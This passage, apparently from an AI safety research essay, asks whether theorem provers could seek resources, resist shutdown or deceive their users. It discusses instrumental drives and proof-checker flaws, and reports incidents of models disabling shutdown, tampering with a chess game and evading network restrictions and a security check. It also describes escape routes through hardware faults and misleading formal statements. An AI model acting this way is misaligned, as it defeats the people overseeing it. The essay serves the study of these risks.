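A human mathematician has a body, speaks a language, has spent a lifetime among people, and can open a bank account or stand for parliament. A mathematics-only system has none of these advantages. If mathematicians rarely gain power even with them, a single system of similar mathematical ability should gain it even more rarely.

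The human figures probably also overstate how much power mathematical ability brings on its own, because people who have it tend to have many other abilities too. Nearly all of Kell and colleagues' participants could have succeeded through their verbal ability alone. Their careers are therefore a better guide to general models such as Claude than to a specialised prover.

The comparison is least reliable where machines have advantages that no mathematician has had. Operators can copy a system and run it faster. If 10,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do 100,000 years of mathematical work in one year. AI Impacts treats the total amount of such work as what matters. It thinks AI systems together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems together as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

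How much copying helps depends on why mathematicians have so little power. If mathematical skill doesn't turn into power, 10,000 copies of a system are no more dangerous than one. If turning skill into power takes institutions, the copies can replace some of the people in them, since a large part of what Simons built was a group of excellent mathematicians working together. But they can't replace the voters, bankers and soldiers, and copying a system that has no knowledge of people doesn't add any. Some gains also shrink as the copies multiply. For example, a thousand copies of one trading program would all try to buy the same underpriced asset and bid up its price.

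Human data also can't show what happens beyond the human range. AI Impacts answers a similar objection by pointing out that people already differ enormously. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, a gap comparable to some estimates of the distance between amateur and random play. This reply is reasonable for a system slightly better than the best mathematicians, but it is weaker for one that could settle in an afternoon questions that would take the whole profession a century, because nobody has ever worked with or employed anyone that capable.

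Another difference is that mathematicians can refuse to work for an employer. Grothendieck resigned from his institute in 1970 because it took money from the French defence ministry, and nobody could hire another mathematician like him. Simons had to offer his researchers enough to keep them from leaving for a rival. The owner of a prover can run as many copies as the hardware allows without sharing the profits, and no copy will object to the work unless the system has goals of its own.

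## Can a system judge which mathematics matters without modelling mathematicians?

A prover needs someone to give it statements to prove. Chen and Jiang divide mathematical research into discovering patterns, proving theorems and constructing counterexamples. AlphaProof does not discover patterns. A language model wrote its exercises, and people at OpenAI chose the problems behind the October release. A system that worked alone would have to choose its own problems, definitions and conjectures. Choosing them well takes what mathematicians call taste, because nearly all the true statements it could choose are worthless.

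If taste is the ability to predict what mathematicians will find deep or useful, then a system that has taste has modelled people, and closed knowledge fails. But if value can be defined inside mathematics, for example by how much a theorem shortens later proofs, a system could have taste without knowing that mathematicians exist.

### How mathematicians explain value

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics. He objected to the popular model, in which mathematicians start from axioms, ask questions and look for proofs, because it doesn't explain where the questions come from. He compared piling up theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes and then finding that you didn't want them. He also suggested defining mathematics as numbers, geometry and whatever else mathematicians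 study, and mathematicians as the humans who advance human understanding of it. A system whose theorems nobody read would contribute nothing to mathematics in this sense.

Thurston's own career gave him an example. As a young man he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston believed that plenty of good questions remained. But his papers were hard to learn from and newcomers saw little credit left to win, so hardly anyone wanted to work on those questions, even though they were as deep as before.

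*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example in an article criticising speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they replied that he was describing the kind of understanding a teacher might want to give students, and that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published proofs.

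Terence Tao takes a position between the two accounts in *What is good mathematics?* (2007). He lists 21 qualities that good mathematics can have and remarks that most of them, apart from rigour, are somewhat subjective. Some, such as good teaching and good public relations, make no sense without people. Others look definable from mathematics alone, such as a result's exact match with the known counterexamples or a lemma's repeated use in later proofs.

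Tao thinks the best work also belongs to a larger story, which is hard to recognise except in hindsight. His example is Szemerédi's theorem, that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced runs of any length. Attempts to understand it produced four different kinds of proof and helped Tao and Ben Green show that the primes contain such runs too. Tao tentatively conjectures that there is a universal notion of quality, because mathematics that is good in one way often leads to mathematics that is good in other ways. If he is right, a system might find that notion without studying mathematicians.

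### Three true statements

Definitions of value inside mathematics can disagree badly, even about easy cases. Consider these statements:

1. There are infinitely many primes.
2. The number 104,729 is prime.
3. In any group, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. The number 104,729 is the last one on a printout of the first 10,000 primes. A machine conjectured the group statement. A group is a collection of things that can be combined in a way resembling multiplication, where e changes nothing and g⁻¹ undoes g. Both sides of the conclusion equal e, so the statement amounts to e = e.

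One internal standard is compression, measured here as the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement. The statement that 104,729 is prime is a few words long, and proving it by trial division takes 66 divisions. Euclid's proof has about five steps. The proof of the group statement has nine steps, but the statement has about 20 symbols. Another standard is generality, the range of objects a statement covers. The group statement applies to every group, Euclid's theorem only to whole numbers, and the statement about 104,729 only to that number. The last standard is use in later proofs. Number theorists use Euclid's theorem constantly, somebody might occasionally need a specific prime, and nobody needs the group statement.

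| Statement | Compression | Generality | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many primes | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| 104,729 is prime | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Group statement | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |

Each standard puts a different statement first. Mathematicians would pick Euclid's theorem and wouldn't much care how the others were ordered. If we add up the ranks and the lowest total comes first, Euclid's theorem also leads, with 5 points against 6 and 7. But if compression counts three times as much as each of the other standards, the statement about 104,729 leads, with 8 points against 9 for Euclid's theorem. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the obvious way to check them is to compare the result with what mathematicians prefer.

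Later use seems the most sensible of these standards, but it depends on which proofs someone writes next. A system that later proved thousands of padded identities could cite the group statement in all of them.

### Predicting what mathematicians single out

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) measured how well such standards predict human choices. The people who write Mathlib often list a file's main results at the top, and 3,205 theorems appear in these lists. Gangloff fitted weights to features of each theorem, including the size of its statement and proof and the height of the chain of earlier results beneath it. Given a main result and another theorem from the same subfield, the weighted score ranked the main result higher 78% of the time, against 50% by chance. The height of the chain alone gave 72.5%, about four-fifths of the improvement over chance. Including a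 theorem's use in later results did not improve the predictions.

For comparison, a general language model rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. When given the proofs, it did about as well as the weighted score. It did better only on curated lists, such as a list of 100 well-known theorems, because it had learned which results people teach and treat as landmarks. A model trained on a great deal of text about people therefore had little advantage over a formula made mostly of structural measurements, although language models also produced some of the formula's measurements.

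The same preferences appear in Metamath, a library with a different logic and different authors. Weights fitted on Mathlib predicted which Metamath theorems belong to the list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted on Metamath itself (77% versus 78%). This fits Tao's conjecture, but Gangloff warns that all the judges are human and may have learned to value the same things.

A bigger problem for an internal standard is that people had already filtered out most of the uninteresting results. A tall chain of earlier results is a good sign in Mathlib because somebody thought each result worth including, but a machine can build a chain of any height from trivial steps. Gangloff tested something close to this by having a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. Without using the text that precedes a theorem in its file, the weighted score picked the real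 theorem from its variants only 33% of the time, compared with 21% for a random choice. Even that small advantage mostly disappeared on kinds of variant that weren't used to fit the score. A system that generates its own mathematics would produce enormous numbers of dull variants, so it would most need good judgement in the cases where these measures are weakest.

It is hard to judge a definition by its form, and its later use is a better guide, so Gangloff suggests that a system could adopt a definition provisionally and see what it leads to. This takes time but doesn't require any knowledge of people.

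There is still a good argument that a machine would develop some taste of its own. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) repeatedly replaced the defined terms in Mathlib with their definitions until only primitive symbols were left. The longest entry grew to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. They propose compression as a measure of how interesting mathematics is, and connect people's liking for it to limited human memory. But every prover has limits, and proofs that use no lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs that do, so even a system with no knowledge of humans would benefit from good lemmas and definitions. A system with a larger memory than ours might benefit from different ones.

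### Systems that invent mathematics

Programs have been choosing which mathematics to explore since the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat's AM conjectured that every whole number factors into primes in only one way. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports that AM relied on 243 rules of thumb, which means that much of its basis for judging what was interesting came from Lenat.

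The group statement comes from Minimo, a system that Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. Minimo started from a randomly initialised network and the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory, with no human proofs or text. It made up conjectures, tried to prove them, and trained itself to produce ones it could prove only with difficulty. After five rounds, the longest proofs in group theory had grown from four steps to nine. Minimo also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook it had never trained on. But it made its conjectures harder mainly by making them longer.

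Of all these systems, Minimo comes closest to closed knowledge, and its conjectures are the dullest. That doesn't prove that taste requires modelling mathematicians, because Minimo was small and couldn't save a theorem to use in later proofs. Poesia and colleagues say this inability to reuse theorems is why its statements became so convoluted. A much larger system that accumulated lemmas and definitions would be a fairer test of the internal account.

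Tsoukalas and colleagues gave their system more help. A language model wrote short programs that scored new concepts by features such as the number of steps needed to construct them. These scores guided a search, and the system kept programs whose searches rediscovered items from a set of 180 that the researchers had taken from a number theory textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, the best programs found about 24 of the 180 on average, compared with 4 for random search and 9 for the best hand-written measure. The system rediscovered powers and prime numbers, but it struggled to find the textbook's conjectures and sometimes filled its theory with empty statements about equality.

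These programs blur the distinction between the two accounts. A finished program refers only to mathematics, but it was kept because it led to what a human author had put in a textbook. More recent systems vary in the same way. Gangloff reports that one chooses conjectures by the ratio of proof length to statement length, another favors statements it can barely prove, and others use critic agents to judge. In practice the judge is usually a language model, whose training data includes a lot of text about people.

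### What a library reveals about its authors

Knowledge about mathematicians also enters through the training text, even if the system never has to judge anything. Papers contain acknowledgements, jokes, accounts of who proved what first, and complaints about referees. Thurston explains in his essay how a famous theorem raises its author's status, why students abandon a field, and how much mathematicians want credit. The essay is on a preprint server alongside ordinary mathematics, so a developer who downloaded everything filed under mathematics would also be training the system on descriptions of mathematicians' motives.

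Formal libraries are easier to clean. A developer could delete the comments, author lists and edit history from Mathlib and replace every name with a number. Gangloff already hid theorem names from the language models, because a famous name reveals how well known a theorem is.

A clever system could still work out a few things about the authors. It could infer that they existed, since something must have picked these few hundred thousand statements from infinitely many true ones. Aksenov and colleagues found that definitions in Mathlib stay about equally short no matter how many layers of earlier definitions they build on, which suggests authors who can't hold much in mind at once. Mathlib contains a test for divisibility by 9 that adds up a number's decimal digits, so ten evidently mattered to them, although the system couldn't learn from the theorems that they have ten fingers. Differences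 in style would suggest that there were many authors. Gangloff found that in ordinary papers, individual mathematicians have small but stable preferences about which results they highlight, so removing names doesn't remove every trace of a person.

None of this would be much use for deceiving anyone, because it reveals nothing about what the operators fear, whom they trust or how they would react to a lie. A library with theorems about auctions and voting would reveal more, but worried builders could leave those out. Strictly speaking, no system that learns from a human library satisfies closed knowledge. The weaker requirement, that the system can't predict or persuade particular people, looks achievable with a carefully stripped formal library.

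### Proving and proposing

A system that only answers given questions can manage without modelling mathematicians. It has to choose lemmas, but a lemma is good enough if it helps to finish the proof, and Lean can confirm this without anybody's opinion.

If the system also proposes theorems, someone or something has to separate the good proposals from the rest. People could do all the sorting, which would keep information about them out of the system, but the system could produce conjectures far faster than people could read them. A general language model could do the sorting, but that would add a component containing a great deal of information about people. Or researchers could fit a formula to human choices and give the system only the formula. If the formula had fifteen weights of three digits each, the weights would contain about 150 bits, as much as 19 characters of plain text, so the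 system would learn very little about mathematicians from them. The researchers would have to leave out any measurement that requires a language model.

A system rewarded for high scores on the formula would look for worthless statements that score well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) reports that Tao warned of the same danger in a 2026 lecture, because AI companies have financial reasons to chase impressive results. The researchers would keep correcting the formula, and the system would learn a little more about what people like from each correction. If they trained it directly on mathematicians' verdicts, it would be learning to predict approval, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant mean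 by a human model. Lean could confirm that the system's theorems were true, but it couldn't detect theorems that only looked deep.

Proposing problems also directs mathematicians' attention. Thurston unintentionally led other mathematicians to leave a field, and a system that suggested most of the problems they worked on could affect many fields at once. Usually this would change little besides careers. But if the system had goals of its own and knew of a weakness in a widely used code, it could steer mathematicians away from that weakness by proposing other problems, without stating anything false.

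## Would a theorem prover have reasons to acquire resources or avoid being switched off?

An AI system would steer mathematicians away from something only if it had a reason to. A prover's builders are unlikely to give it the goal of gaining power, but several researchers have argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to seek computers, money and its own survival. If that is true of the goal of proving theorems, the confined goals claim fails for any prover capable enough to act on those reasons.

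### The chess robot and the Riemann Hypothesis

Steve Omohundro makes the classic version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot that plays chess. He argues that unless its builders take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours, because each helps the robot play chess.

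A robot whose goal is to win at chess can't play while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on (Omohundro 2016, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*). More computing power would also help it win, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) also lists money for chess books and tutors as useful. A better algorithm would help in every later game, so the robot has a reason to rewrite its own software. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since it would win fewer chess games if somebody changed that goal to winning at draughts.

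Acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off are instrumental drives, though Bostrom (2012) finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he points out that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, even though doing so helps them avoid trouble that would get in the way of many other aims.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, applied similar reasoning to mathematics when he speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) cite a textbook for this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The Alignment Forum entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* has the AI use up the whole solar system, and says only that the idea possibly originated with Minsky. Bostrom retold the story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*,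 while his 2012 paper has an AI that calculates decimals of pi instead.

An AI calculating the decimals of pi could always use another computer because the decimals never end, whereas an AI that only has to settle the Riemann Hypothesis could stop once it had a proof. But Bostrom argues that even an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32. Similarly, an AI that was 99.9999% sure of its proof could become slightly surer by checking it again on another machine. If acquiring more machines had no downside and it had nothing better to do, it would keep acquiring them.

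### What the argument assumes

Omohundro meant his argument to cover theorem provers. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, mentions them by name and says that it doesn't matter how a system works inside. But he also defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal. That definition contains most of what the argument needs:

1. The system has a goal about the physical world.
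2. It has a model of that world, including the machine it runs on.
3. It plans over that model, choosing actions for their predicted effect on its goal.
4. It has some means of carrying those actions out.

The first premise is easy to assume by accident. Whether the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof is a mathematical fact that supercomputers can't change. Computers become useful only if the goal is a physical event, such as this machine printing a proof by Friday.

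Omohundro discusses a related choice for the chess robot. If its goal is to maximize the register that counts its wins, it can increase the number without playing. He proposes stating the goal in terms of what people want to happen in the world. If a prover's goal were stated this way, a false "accepted" from the proof checker would not satisfy it, but the goal would also supply the first premise.

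Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and give the final state of each region a number. The agent's utility is the sum of these numbers, and it picks the plan with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if the region's number is the same whatever happens there. They call a course of action a cheap lunch if it brings in new resources and replaces any that it uses. They prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, it can add a cheap lunch there without lowering its total, provided the cheap lunch uses only resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle.

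That alone doesn't give the agent a reason to take anything. It has a reason when its best plan requires the extra resources. Suppose a prover needs 100 machine-days to find a proof before its deadline and has 60. Taking over a nearby data centre would use up 10 and yield 80, leaving it with 130. If the prover cares only about the proof, its best plan includes the takeover. If it already had 200 machine-days, it would gain nothing from the takeover, but its goal would give it no reason to avoid one either.

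A builder could also intervene in this model by limiting the list of actions available to the agent in each region. If the only action listed for the data centre is to do nothing, the takeover is impossible. But the list can grow as the agent gains resources, which here include techniques. A prover that discovered a new way to use its own computer might therefore gain actions its builders never considered.

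Some philosophers doubt that the drives are as universal as Omohundro and Bostrom believe. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that they are biased towards leaving less to chance and preserving their desires, but he is sceptical about most of the other drives on Bostrom's list, including resource acquisition. His scepticism matters less for provers than for AI in general, because a prover's goal isn't random. AlphaProof solved more problems when it had more computing time, so we already know that computing power helps with this goal.

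Bostrom himself says that survival is useful only to an agent whose goal extends into the future, and that resources are worth seeking only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A prover whose only goal was to prove one theorem within an hour would have no reason to survive past the hour, but it would have a reason to stay switched on until it found the proof.

### What chess engines lack

Real chess programs have long played much better than Omohundro's robot would need to. Stockfish, a free program, can beat any human player while running on a phone, yet nobody has reported a chess engine trying to stop its user from closing it.

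Stockfish plans better than any person, but only over chess positions. A position records where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and a few other facts about the game, but not whether the phone running the engine is on. When the user reaches for the off switch, the position stays the same, so the engine has no reason to prefer a different move. Stockfish therefore has no goal about the physical world and no model of it, and its moves would be a poor means of acting on it. It does manage a resource by deciding how much of its remaining clock time to use on each move. But the user sets the clock and the number of processor cores, and the engine doesn't search for ways to change either.

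Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) turns this into a general objection to Omohundro. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of positions that its programmers defined, so the program cannot, by definition, pursue that goal by other means. This is right about Stockfish, but the world model of Omohundro's robot includes the fact that money buys chess lessons, so its search space already extends well beyond the board.

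Chess engines went from amateur strength to far beyond every human without acquiring drives to gain resources or avoid being switched off. This is evidence against the view that skill alone produces such drives. It doesn't show what would happen with an equally strong player that also knew about power switches.

AlphaProof is much closer to Stockfish than to the robot. The goals in its search are Lean statements and its actions are tactics, and neither involves the power supply. This is also why Yudkowsky thought that a search strong enough to prove hard theorems might not need to be reflective. But the builders of a prover have good reasons to give it more freedom, and each added freedom could make some of the missing premises true.

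A theorem prover's operators might start by letting it decide how long to work on each problem. If using more computing time doesn't reduce its reward, training will probably teach it to request the maximum nearly every time. This is a form of resource seeking, but the prover doesn't need a plan or any idea of what a computer is, because training reinforces whatever tends to precede a reward. A fixed limit on computing time would contain this behaviour. The limit would be less reliable if the prover could also predict which requests its operators approve, since it would then have a small model of people and something to plan about.

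A theorem prover allowed to write and run programs could act on its own machine, at first without understanding how. If one of its programs happened to slow down another user's job and free some memory, the prover might find more proofs, and training would then reinforce whatever had produced that program.

Internet access would add the most, because the system could read about data centres and the people who run them, and could also send messages or rent machines. If its planning skill carried over to this new subject, only the first premise would remain in doubt, and training might not reveal whether it held. One prover might care only about the theorem in front of it, and another about the total number of its proofs that Lean will ever accept. If neither can affect later problems during training, they behave identically and earn the same rewards. They would behave differently only once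 they could affect those problems, for instance by preventing a shutdown.

### Success on an idealised computer

One proposal for a self-improving mathematical oracle is meant to remove the first premise by changing what counts as success. It scores a program by what the program would do on an idealised computer, a mathematical object with memory and rules but no chips, power supply or network. What a program does on that computer after a trillion steps is a mathematical fact, like the trillionth digit of pi.

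In this scheme, a question is a property, and an answer is an object together with a proof that it has the property. A program answers a question in time if it halts on the idealised computer within the allowed number of steps and outputs an answer that a proof checker accepts. The program's strength is the probability that it answers in time a question drawn at random from a chosen collection. If the collection holds 1,000 equally likely questions and the program answers 400 of them within the allowed trillion steps, its strength is 0.4.

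The operators can then treat self-improvement as another question. They ask the first oracle for a program with a strength of at least 0.5, along with a proof that the program has this strength and always shuts down when it finishes. The first oracle answers and switches itself off. The operators check the proof, start the new program, and ask it for one with a strength of 0.6. The system improves only when they ask, and they decide how large a step to request.

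Suppose the new program finds a certain proof at step 600 billion. If it took over a thousand other computers, it might reach that step sooner in real time, but its score wouldn't change because the proof would still come at step 600 billion. Tricking the operators wouldn't help either, because the idealised computer has none. The program would also gain nothing by resisting shutdown, since a program that fails to halt hasn't answered the question.

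The proof of strength may be hard to get. For 1,000 questions at a trillion steps each, the obvious proof traces up to 10¹⁵ steps of computation. If the program is a large neural network, a much shorter proof may not exist.

The proposer admits a more basic weakness. The first oracle looks for any program that scores well on the idealised computer, and the easiest one to find might also probe its real machine for a way out, because the same general principles of problem solving could produce both behaviours. Hubinger's worry about models built inside the sandbox applies especially here, since in every step of the scheme one model builds another. As a partial remedy, the proposer gives higher scores to programs that find their proofs earlier. This discourages wasted steps and leaves the program no use for the time between finding a proof and the deadline.

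The halting proof also covers only the idealised computer. In some real memory chips, repeatedly reading the same cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells. This would achieve nothing on the idealised computer, but on a real one it could alter the program that was supposed to halt. One reader of the proposal expected weaker provers to be able to produce provably secure operating systems and sandboxes first, so that a later oracle could escape only through hardware faults like this one.

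Giammona proposes a simpler design, a counterfactual oracle whose answers are scored only when nobody reads them, which removes the reward for manipulating readers. The oracle gives a formal proof of an important theorem, and its loss is 0 if a proof checker accepts the proof and 1 if it doesn't. It could still gain by exploiting a bug in the checker, so Giammona suggests choosing at random among several checkers. If a bug affected only one checker in five, a false proof that relied on it would be accepted a fifth of the time.

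Both designs define success carefully, but training may still produce a system that pursues something else. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that an oracle blind to the consequences of its own answers would be ideal for safety, but that one is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to train for it.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper, deals with shutdown and changes of goal more directly. A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or turn it off. The method has the system predict the reward it would get if it could prevent a change without giving anything up, then gives it that reward when it accepts the change. For example, a prover might expect 100 points if it keeps its current goal and 60 if its operators change it. Under the new rule it gets 100 either way, so it has no reason to put effort into resisting. The paper claims that this works for nearly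 any goal without making the system perform worse. The method would let builders keep a goal about the physical world, but they would still have to get the system to adopt the transformed goal.

### General models that went beyond their task

The clearest recent cases involve general language models with access to tools. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several models to win a game against a strong chess engine. Some tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. The engine was far better at chess than the models, but it only played the game.

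Palisade also gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. In 7 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown despite an instruction to allow it. This looks very much like the behavior Omohundro predicted, and it occurred in a system that was doing mathematics. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models they tested no longer resisted when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. The models may therefore have misjudged which instruction mattered more, without placing any value on staying on.

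In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the same model, which can work on its own for very long periods, later broke its instructions during internal use.

In the case that OpenAI describes most fully, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, not on mathematics. It found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it off the outside network. Earlier models had given up at that point.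 OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

In a second case, the model noticed that other systems had solved the problem it was working on. It tried to get their private solutions and deliberately worked around a security check. OpenAI doesn't say what the problem was, so it may have been mathematical.

The second case fits the argument about drives better than the first. Other systems' solutions would have helped the model complete its task, whereas the public upload did nothing to improve its result. The upload looks more like a choice between conflicting instructions, made by a system that kept trying when it was blocked. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training on this helped. It paused access to the model, added a monitor that follows a whole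 run instead of judging each action separately, and replayed some of the earlier situations. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity.

None of these models tried to gain power for its own use, and none planned beyond its task. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argued in June 2026 that we should expect this from current methods. Developers train models on tasks that last a week at most, so he expects models to learn to pursue short-term reward without developing the ambitious long-term goals that seeking power would require.

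The incidents are weak evidence about strict provers, because the models had nearly everything those provers lack. Their training data covered computer security and the people and websites involved in their tasks. They could run commands, and in OpenAI's first case the model could reach the outside network once it found a gap. AlphaProof couldn't have uploaded anything to a public website, because it had no representation of one and no tactic for reaching it.

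They are much better evidence about provers built on general models. Giving these systems a narrow task did little to limit their behavior, and rewarding a general model only for proofs doesn't remove what it has already learned about computers and people.

Researchers could test how much each premise matters by starting with a small specialised prover in an isolated environment, then letting it control its computing time, and then letting it run programs. At each stage, they could check whether it took more resources than they had assigned it. If it did so before learning anything about people or the outside world, keeping a prover ignorant of them would offer much less protection than the example of Stockfish suggests.

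## Does checking every proof by machine make the output safe?

A prover with unwanted goals could still be useful if nobody had to trust it. Mathematicians have looked for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for more than 160 years, but Lean's kernel could check one mechanically. If the kernel accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a Fields medallist or an AI system that wants to escape wrote it.

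The main safety argument for formal proof is that a machine checks every proof. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) rely on this argument in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, where they use AI provers to verify cryptographic code. They write that the Lean kernel checks every proof, so AI output "cannot compromise soundness". A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

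But soundness only rules out false theorems. A file can prove something other than what people think it proves, exploit a flaw in the checker, or contain code that damages the computer that opens it. Even a flawless proof can establish a dangerous result or carry a message in the way it is written.

### Proof as a plan for controlling AI

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extend the argument from theorems to almost anything an AI might do. They argue that even a superintelligence can't prove a falsehood, so people can rely on its proofs whatever its goals are. They would therefore let a powerful AI system take an action only after it proves the action is safe.

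Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is built from proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a formal proof that running them will satisfy some specification. Computer chips would not run a program without such a proof, and secure devices would also check proofs before taking physical actions. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants an AI to design a deadly virus. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones that spread the virus would each require a proof of safety, so the group could fail at any of these stages.

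Producing such code takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do most of this, but they want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. They put off requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with ones they consider easier. For example, they think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But an intruder who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the theorem would still be true if that intruder got in.

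David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, puts more emphasis on describing the world. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), he argues that testing won't be reliable enough to certify powerful AI, because such systems may exploit situations that no human has experienced. Even Go programs that play far better than people have surprising weaknesses. He sees mathematical proof as a better foundation, provided that it rests on models of the world that people can audit. These models would have to cover both physical phenomena and the social conditions for human flourishing. He believes they can eventually be built, and ARIA has launched its Safeguarded AI programme to work in this area.

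The main objection to both plans is that a proof covers a model of the world, not the world itself. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery drone never flies over a hospital. In their model, the drone is wherever its satellite receiver reports it to be. Somebody who broadcasts a false satellite signal can send the drone over the hospital without contradicting the theorem. The engineers could add false signals to the model, but they would have to decide which kinds of false signal are possible.

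A large model contains many assumptions like this. If there are 1,000 independent assumptions and each is 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, however many times the proof is checked.

A defender of the plans can reply that the proof at least makes the assumptions explicit. An attacker has to violate one of those assumptions, whereas an attacker of ordinary software can use any bug its developers overlooked. I think this is a good reason to want such proofs, but they fall short of the guarantee Tegmark and Omohundro promise.

 

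The objection doesn't apply to a theorem about prime numbers, which contains no claim about drones or passwords. It therefore doesn't apply to a mathematics-only system until somebody uses one of the system's theorems to conclude something about a physical machine.

### The wrong statement

The specification problem also arises in pure mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims about Lean, gives an example. A line of Lean code states that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false, because in Lean 0 is a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

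This mistake is harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is worse. If the statement had required n to be a multiple of 4, a prover could have returned a valid proof of something Fermat could already prove in the seventeenth century.

A recent dispute about physics is an example. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, and described this as part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes that form unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory. If the post is right,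 the announcement is misleading even if the kernel checked every line correctly.

Anyone who knows Lean can compare a short statement with the theorem it is supposed to express. But some statements are very long, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the definitions they need. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI wrote. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most irregular groups.

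In Xena's view, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for accidental errors, since a miscopied definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. A proof is much weaker evidence if the system is deceptive, because it could choose an error that leaves the statement provable.

### Flaws in the checker and code in the files

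Lean's website says that its small kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". In August 2026, Lean's developers published two accounts of flaws in that kernel. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel.

One such flaw can be enough to prove anything. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a system that gets Lean to accept a proof that 0 = 1 can add one line to turn it into a "proof" of the Riemann Hypothesis.

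Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several programs. If three kernels each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three accepted it would be one in a million. The chance would be much higher if they shared a flaw, as they would if the mistake were in Lean's logic itself.

One of the new kernels, con-leche, addresses that possibility with a formal proof that everything it accepts can be interpreted within set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Another kernel, con-ron, therefore implements the same checking algorithm in the programming language Rust, which makes the two unlikely to share such a bug.

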